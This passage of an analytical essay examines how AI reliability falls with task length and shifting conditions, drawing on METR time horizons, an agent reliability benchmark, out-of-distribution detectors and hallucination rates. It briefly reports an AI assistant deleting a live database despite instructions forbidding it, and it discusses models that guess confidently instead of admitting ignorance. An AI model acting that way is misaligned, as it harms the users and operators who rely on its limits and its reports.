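With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, the model completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks. With p = 0.999, the halfway point moves to about 693 steps. A tester who tried only 10-step and 500-step tasks would see the model complete most of the short ones and fail almost all of the long ones, although the risk per step had not changed.

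Plotted against the number of steps, this success rate falls fastest at the start and then flattens out, because each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes. The curve looks like a cliff when each mark on the horizontal axis multiplies the number of steps. This happens when the axis shows the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant risk per move that solved 5 disks 90% of the time would solve 7 disks 65% of the time, 8 disks 42%, 9 disks 18% and 10 disks 3%.

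Part of the reported collapse fits this calculation. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and none of the 9-disk puzzles. Adding the ninth disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the risk of error per move is constant, that squares the success rate, to about 3.3%. At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail 43% of the time, so the drop to zero is weak evidence of a sudden change.

But a constant risk can't explain all of the results. The 8-disk results suggest that half of all attempts had failed by move 40. If the risk per move were constant, only 58% of attempts would get through the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The larger puzzles must have made each move riskier, so accuracy fell more steeply than pⁿ predicts. This is the best evidence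 in these experiments for a sharp fall, though the models are now old.

#### All-or-nothing scoring

The simulator gave no credit for a solution with one wrong move. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) had identified a similar effect in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that larger models often seem to acquire an ability suddenly because the test counts only perfect answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and bigger models get 80%, 90% and then 99% of the parts right. If errors are independent, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, while the share of correct parts rises much more gradually.

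The same arithmetic applies to longer tasks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba models, which use a different design from most language models, on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 8 disks. On 12-disk puzzles, the models got at least 99.75% of tokens (pieces of text) right, but the share they solved completely varied between training runs. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves. Even if each move were a single token, a model that made errors independently on 0.25% of tokens would solve the puzzle only about once in 28,000 attempts.

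Scoring each step separately shows whether the model has become worse at its work. All-or-nothing scoring is also useful when one mistake can make the whole result unusable. A program with one misplaced bracket, for example, may not run at all, while a report with one wrong date is still mostly useful. How steep the decline is for the user therefore depends partly on whether the task tolerates mistakes.

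#### When the risk per step changes

In long tasks, early mistakes may make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a task in which nearly all of them got the first step right. As the number of turns grew, the smaller models fell further behind the larger ones in accuracy per turn. If the risk of a mistake were the same at every turn, accuracy per turn would not depend on the number of turns.

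The success rate falls more steeply with task length if the risk of failure rises from step to step. With a constant risk per step, a task has to become about 22 times as long for the success rate to drop from 90% to 10%. If the risk of each step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, a task less than 5 times as long is enough. Removing old working can keep the model from being misled by it. In one set-up in *LEAD* (2026), the model sees only the puzzle's current position, makes a single move, and then starts afresh from the new position.

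Agents can also notice mistakes and correct them, which makes the fall gentler. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, the risk per step of an error that ruins the task is

(1 − p)(1 − r).

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs a fraction r = 0.9 of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step is 0.001. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then 693 steps, compared with 69 without repair. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

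Checking every step can greatly extend the limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves without a mistake. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail at this on its own. If it chose each move five times and followed the majority, and its errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million moves. It would then finish a million-move puzzle about 99% of the time. In practice, a model's errors tend to coincide, so voting usually helps less than this.

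### The length of software tasks

Few tasks consist of identical steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers run each model about eight times on each task and fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time.

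In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. Newer models have since made the problem worse. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

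The two horizons together show how steeply success falls. With a constant risk per minute of human work,

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32,

so the 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2025 analysis by Toby Ord that found a constant-risk model to fit METR's data. They describe the 80% horizon as roughly four times shorter, slightly more than the formula gives.

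For Claude Opus 4.6, however, the 50% horizon was 11 to 14 times as long as the 80% horizon. Even at the bottom of Cotra's interval, it would be 5 times as long, although the 80% figure is uncertain too. This model's success therefore seems to fall more gently with task length than it would under a constant risk of failure. On METR's curve, tasks would have to become more than 100 times as long for success to drop from 80% to 20%, compared with about 7 times as long under a constant risk.

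The average decline may be gradual partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. As tasks get longer, an agent might start failing the hard ones while still succeeding at the easy ones. As with the darkening photographs, a gradual average decline doesn't rule out a sudden failure on a particular task. METR's method also can't reveal a sudden drop, because it fits a smooth curve whatever the data look like.

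Performance does not always fall from one range of task lengths to the next. In a forum discussion, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a commenter pointed out that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. This could be an accident of which tasks METR included. The collection that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more and none takes over 30 hours. In a March note, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty.

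The time a task takes people is also an uneven scale for its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a method that allows a curved relation between the two. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's performance could look stable up to 30 minutes and then seem to hit a limit, simply because the tasks start getting harder there.

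The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Such an error would change both horizons by about the same factor, so it would affect the ratio between them much less.

Moving a model to a new setting may reduce its performance more than giving it longer tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

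### Changes in working conditions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ran the broadest experiment on how agents cope with such changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code to answer a question. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service, changing bookings or issuing refunds in a simulated database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

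They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task under the same conditions had the same outcome, used similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes often differed, for all models |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy | High with faults and new formats, variable with reworded instructions |
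| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Better average confidence in recent models, but uneven success at spotting failures |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how severe the violations were | Fewer violations in the most recent models |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Two of the three robustness measures, which make up two-ninths of the score, were already near their maximum for most models, so they could hardly improve. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that many harmless runs could not hide a rare disaster. They mention Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

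#### Faults and new formats

To test robustness to faults, Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of timing out, returning an error or being refused. Most models lost little accuracy, which looks like graceful degradation.

The test was milder than the 20% failure rate suggests. In the published outline of the program, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the actual program matches the outline, only about 2% of calls ended in a failure the agent had to handle. In a task with 20 calls, the agent would meet at least one such failure about 35% of the time.

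The researchers also changed the format of the data and tools, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber". Most models handled this well too. A conventional program that looked for the old field name would have stopped working, so the agents were less brittle than ordinary software in this respect. But the researchers used the middle of three strengths for these results. The severe version also abbreviates names and adds irrelevant material.

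Neither test shows whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as changes get stronger, because each test used changes of only one strength. A robustness score of 0.75, for example, could mean that accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, but it doesn't show what accuracy would be under a weaker or stronger change.

#### Reworded instructions

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five versions, as a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The loss varied widely between models and was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. In an open-ended search on GAIA, the same misreading can send the agent to the wrong websites, and each later step builds on the mistake.

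This resembles the sensitivity to wording in *Brittlebench*, except that an agent can turn one misreading into a long series of wrong actions. The drop in performance is hard to describe as a fall past a limit, because people write to chatbots in this style every day and the reworded tasks are therefore well inside the intended use.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. In one published variation, the user names Paris, so the agent has less to work out. Other variations might accidentally make a task harder, and the resulting losses would not be evidence of brittleness.

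#### Runs that disagree

Many failures happened without any change in conditions. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and turned randomness off where the model allowed it. Outcomes can still vary, because a busy server may do its calculations in a slightly different order and a tiny numerical difference can change a word. For each task, let p̂ be the share of runs that succeeded. Outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²:

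C = [(2p̂₁ − 1)² + … + (2p̂_T − 1)²] / T.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four runs agree, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Suppose one agent always solves the same 6 tasks out of 10 and always fails the other 4, while another solves every task in three runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the 6 tasks it can do, but the second would fail two runs in five whichever of the tasks it was given.

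The score is easier to interpret as a rate of agreement. If a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = [1 + (2p − 1)²] / 2.

A consistency of 0.6 therefore means that two runs agree on about 80% of tasks. With only five runs, the measured score is somewhat too high for unstable tasks. An agent that tossed a coin would average 0.2, although its true consistency is zero.

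Consistency was low to modest for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

These disagreements are unreliability within the bounds rather than declines past a limit, because the task has not changed. They also make declines harder to measure. If a model solves a task in its usual format and fails it in a new one, the failure may come from the model's tendency to vary between runs and not from the new format. Only repeated runs in both formats can show which is responsible.

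The results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single set-up of tools and instructions around the model. An agent might be more consistent with a different set-up, such as one that makes it check its work before acting. There are also only 26 airline tasks, so one task that an agent always fails lowers its accuracy there by almost 4 percentage points.

#### Warning of failure

An agent that fails often can still be useful if it indicates which answers to check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. On GAIA, recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but no better at telling which tasks they had failed. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the 30% of tasks it failed.

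On τ-bench, most of the models were severely overconfident, and their confidence was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For most of these agents, an airline that checked only the low-confidence cases would have caught hardly more errors than if it had checked the same number at random. McCarthy had complained in 1984 that expert systems similarly gave no warning when they reached their limits.

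## Estimating failure rates when conditions change

An accuracy curve alone doesn't show how often a system will fail in use, because it leaves out how often each level of difficulty occurs. A camera that misreads one picture in five in thick fog may be acceptable in a desert town, where fog is rare, but useless in a harbour where fog is common. An evaluator can estimate how often a system will fail in the conditions where it will be used, instead of deciding whether it is brittle.

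### Grading the conditions

Lohn suggested a new class of safety integrity level for this purpose. Certifiers would sort conditions into qualitative grades, such as in-distribution, near-distribution, and somewhat, far or very far out of distribution. They would estimate how often each grade occurs and decide how well the system has to perform in it. Testers would then measure its performance on real examples of each grade, perhaps supplemented by artificial ones. The grades are in words because certifiers may be unable to put a useful number on how far heavy snow is from the training data. Carmakers already use similar rough verbal ratings for severity, exposure and controllability.

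If a share fᵢ of inputs belongs to grade i, and the system fails on a fraction rᵢ of them, its overall failure rate is

R = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + f_k r_k.

Here is an invented example with three grades:

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 28% |
| Mildly shifted | 4% | 1% | 0.040% | 12% |
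| Strongly shifted | 1% | 20% | 0.200% | 60% |
| All | 100% | | 0.335% | 100% |

About 60% of the failures come from 1% of the inputs. A tester who used only ordinary inputs would report a failure rate of 0.1%, less than a third of the true figure.

A small share of damaged inputs can cause most failures even when the failure rate rises gradually. Suppose the rate is 0.1% for undamaged inputs and rises by 2 percentage points with each of ten levels of damage. If 95% of inputs are undamaged and the rest are spread evenly over the ten levels, the damaged inputs fail 11.1% of the time on average. This 5% of inputs causes 85% of all failures.

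Conversely, a system may fail completely in one condition with little effect on its overall failure rate. If that condition occurs once in 10,000 uses, it adds only 0.01 percentage points. Fixing this failure first because it looks worse on a chart would be a mistake.

That conclusion does not hold if failures at the cliff do far more harm than the others, because the sum counts every failure equally. Pan and colleagues instead measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If failures in strongly shifted conditions were ten times as harmful as the others, they would account for 94% of the harm in the table.

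A limit for each grade also prevents trade-offs that a limit on the total would allow. In the example, a maker could eliminate all errors on ordinary inputs and let the failure rate in strongly shifted conditions rise from 20% to 29.5%. The total would still be 0.335%, but someone who mostly drives at night in the rain would be worse off.

### Unknown frequencies and unforeseen conditions

The frequencies are hard to know before a system is in use. If strongly shifted inputs turn out to be 3% of the total, with correspondingly fewer ordinary ones, the overall failure rate in the example rises from 0.335% to 0.733%. A maker can reduce this uncertainty by first releasing the system in small numbers and recording its inputs, but the records cover only the places and seasons of the trial.

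Conditions that nobody foresaw, such as the truck reversing towards the driverless shuttle, have no grade. A partial remedy is to add a grade for all other conditions and assume the system always fails in them. If people examine 3,000 independent inputs from actual use and find none outside the listed grades, the rule of 3/n gives 95% confidence that such inputs make up at most 0.1% of the total. Counting them all as failures would add 0.1 percentage points, almost a third of the overall rate in the example. For a system that has to be very reliable, this allowance alone would be too large.

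### Distance and difficulty

Numbers could replace the verbal grades if some measure of distance from the training data tracked difficulty. Lohn mentions several candidate measures, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an input is from the average, accounting for which features usually vary together.

Suppose two numbers describe each picture from a car's camera, the brightness of the sky, a, and the brightness of the road, b, both in standard deviations from their averages. They have a correlation of 0.9, because both are high at noon and low at dusk. The squared distance is then

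D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

A picture with a bright sky and a bright road (a = 2, b = 2) has a distance of 2.1. A picture with a bright sky and a dark road (a = 2, b = −2) has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is rare. But the dark road may be fresh asphalt, which the network handles easily.

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) tested it on simple artificial data. It worked very well when the training points were scattered along a straight line, but failed when they lay around an empty, wavy ring. Their average is near the middle of the ring, so the distance is smallest where there are no training data. It also failed when one of ten features had the same value in every training example. A good detector should have rejected any input with a different value for that feature.

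### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have many images from a new setting but no labels for them. Several methods try to predict a network's accuracy from the images alone. One uses the share of images on which the network's confidence exceeds a threshold as the predicted accuracy. Others measure how often different networks agree, or whether a network's answer stays the same when an image is changed slightly.

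In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD test sets, using 1,444 trained models. They counted a method as effective on a test set if the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | What differs from the training data | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 9 |
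| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest level | Corruptions | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C, strongest level | Corruptions | 2 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | Mix of patients in chest X-rays | 1 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0 |
| CelebA, blond men | Mix of people in portraits | 0 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the methods generally work for artificial corruptions but not for many natural shifts. Even for corruptions, results are mixed when the damage is severe. One of the better methods became less effective as corruption increased, so its predictions were worst where an evaluator would most need them. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the failures, because nearly every method worked on NICO++, where the backgrounds vary a great deal.

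The portraits show why a network's confidence can mislead. Most people with blond hair in the training pictures were women, so the networks learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. On the X-rays, six of the ten methods had a negative correlation, so they tended to rank the worse models higher. Two of those six assume that the mix of correct answers hardly changes, which is false for a group made up entirely of ill patients.

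The method based on agreement between networks did best overall, and was effective on 20 of the 29 test sets. But a method can have a perfect rank correlation and still get the failure rates wrong. If three models have true accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40%, a method that predicts 99%, 98% and 97% ranks them perfectly. A certifier could use those predictions to choose the best of the three models, but not to decide whether any of them is safe.

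Labelling some of the new pictures is more reliable. If a network fails on 20% of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures from a grade, its true failure rate for that grade is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. The sample has to come from that grade, because 1,000 pictures drawn from the whole set in the earlier example would include only about ten strongly shifted ones.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

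A system might also detect, while running, that an input is unfamiliar. Some detectors measure the input's distance from the training data. Others measure how evenly the network's confidence is spread over the possible answers, or use signals inside the network. Another kind compresses each input and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on familiar inputs, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so it flags any input with a large error.

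Suppose a detector in the earlier example flags 90% of strongly shifted inputs and 2% of the rest, or about 2.9% of all inputs. If a backup handles all of these correctly, the overall failure rate drops from 0.335% to 0.152%. Only about 6% of the flagged inputs would have led to an error, since the system gets most strongly shifted inputs right. At 1,000 pictures an hour, the detector would send about 29 to a person, more than the 25 that the operator in an earlier example could handle.

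Lohn's main reservation about detectors is that without a backup, the failure rate stays at 0.335%. Detectors are valuable in driver-assistance systems, where a person can take over, but they become less valuable as automation increases. A military system that has lost communications can't get help from a person, and a program that defends a computer network may have to act faster than any person could. If a car's camera detects that it is unreliable, the car can use radar instead. The car then depends on fewer sensors, so its safety depends on how often this happens and on whether the weather that affects the camera also affects the radar.

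#### Harmless and harmful changes

Ordinary detectors of unfamiliar inputs can raise many needless alarms, because many of those inputs do no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a detector to respond to harmful changes. It works with models that take labelled examples as input and make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records.

The detector takes a batch of new cases without labels and a small set of familiar cases with known answers. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on the familiar cases while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict, and the model gets worse on the familiar cases. If the new cases are very different, the model can reverse its predictions on them with little effect on the familiar ones, so an unusually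 small error on the familiar cases is the warning sign.

To decide what counts as unusually small, the detector first runs the procedure on K batches known to be familiar. It raises an alarm if the error for a new batch falls in the lowest fraction α of those results. With settings fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 1/(K + 1),

which is 6% for α = 5% and K = 99.

On 14 datasets, the detector matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful changes and had the best balance of results on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the damage to accuracy, not with the size of the change. But Nguyen and colleagues chose a setting for their main comparison partly using data they knew to be OOD, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that comparison. Their proof that the detector will catch a change applies only to extreme changes, and the proof's condition held on none of the ten datasets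 where they checked it. The detector tests whole batches, so it could show a hospital that this month's patients are different but not which predictions to doubt.

### Language models that guess

A language model can signal that it can't answer a question by saying that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

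The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In autumn 2026 the rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort were at the low end (effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the 59% rate, at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The rate can also change a lot between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The firm then removed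 questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and the 59% come from different sets of questions. However, removing questions that a model got right does not change its rate.

A model with a high hallucination rate can still answer most questions correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives 5.9 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that answers only 20% correctly and has a rate of 10% gives 8. The second model declines to answer a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right, but its user still gets more wrong answers.

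Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest overall score in the test, is a real example. It answered 79% of questions correctly and scored 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed another apparently tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

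Other ways of measuring produce very different figures for the same model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its announcement, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. The newer model's rate is lower in both sets of figures, but a user can't estimate how often it will mislead them from either rate without knowing which questions that rate covers.

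One likely cause of guessing is that most tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so even a wild guess can only help the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages companies to train models that attempt every question. The firm's own score deducts a point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The firm accepts that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing a new feature for a program. The programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

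### Does silent failure belong in the definition?

There is a good case for including silence in the definition of brittleness. Glass breaks without warning, and the expert systems that McCarthy criticised failed without warning too. Silence can also make a failure more harmful, as with MYCIN's cholera advice.

Still, a sharp fall in performance and a lack of warning are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A conventional program that stops with an error message when a field's name changes has failed completely, but with a clear warning. A language model that invents the date of a court case fails silently on an ordinary question, without any change in conditions. A definition of brittleness that required silent failure would exclude the conventional program, which most programmers would call brittle. If silent failure were enough on its own, the term would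 cover nearly every unreliable system.

It seems better to define brittleness without regard to whether failures are silent, and to report silent failures separately for each grade of conditions. Suppose two systems have identical accuracy curves and each fails on 20% of strongly shifted inputs, but one warns of nine failures in ten and the other never warns. If a dependable backup takes over after each warning, the first system leaves its operator with failures on 2% of those inputs and the second on 20%. The report also has to include false alarms, because a system that always gives a warning never fails silently.

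Some failures can be predicted. Pan and colleagues cite *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2026), which studied how long language models stay consistent in conversations with someone who is trying to make them contradict themselves. Abrupt changes in meaning sharply raised the risk of a contradiction, and a statistical model could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer, which would give an operator time to step in.

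### Proposals from reliability engineers

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability means little unless it specifies what counts as a failure, the conditions in which the system will operate, and the evidence. These conditions are broader than a car's operational design domain because they include the intended users, expected inputs and available tools. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and invalid reasoning as failures even when the final result is correct. Counting invalid reasoning as a failure is sensible if the reasoning will guide later actions, but stricter than many users would want for a single factual question.

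To turn failures into a rate, engineers also need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to a tool. In the California tests of driverless cars, Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, with 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars drove much farther, so its rate was 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox, about seven times as high.

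Failures also tend to cluster, which makes estimates less certain than they look. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. Under the usual assumption that events are independent, this trend was 1.9 times its standard error, close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. But the counts varied about twice as much as they would if events were independent. After Pan and colleagues corrected for this, the trend was only 1.3 times its standard error, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance. An evaluator who estimates a failure rate for foggy days faces the same problem if most of the data come from one bad week.

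For rare conditions, Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which engineers have long used to wear out machine parts quickly. A tester can run the system more often than normal, feed it damaged or misleading inputs, or make its surroundings worse with bad weather or faulty tools. This suits Lohn's grades, because a tester can measure the failure rate in each grade without waiting for that grade to occur naturally. But accelerated tests alone can't measure how often each grade occurs, so reporting their raw failure rate would make the system look far worse than it is in normal use.

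Pan and colleagues propose that companies record every failure after releasing a system, find its cause, and treat retraining or a change of permissions as a repair. Engineers can then compare the failure rate before and after the repair. Pan and colleagues also adopt the four dimensions of reliability used by Rabanser and colleagues and add two more: whether people can stop or reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and control the system over time.

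Standards bodies have so far focused on the evaluation process. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method called TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Pan and colleagues describe four stages: setting objectives, designing evaluations for the context, taking measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. Lohn's grades could be part of the second stage. The stages don't determine what failure rate is tolerable, so an evaluator still has to justify that choice.

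The largest gap is in the data, because public registries of AI incidents describe what went wrong but rarely how often the system ran without trouble. Ten reports of an agent deleting a database could come from a thousand tasks or from a billion. Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection of field records that links each failure to the system's version, tools, permissions and amount of use. Without one, outside evaluators must rely mostly on simulated tasks with faults that the testers chose.
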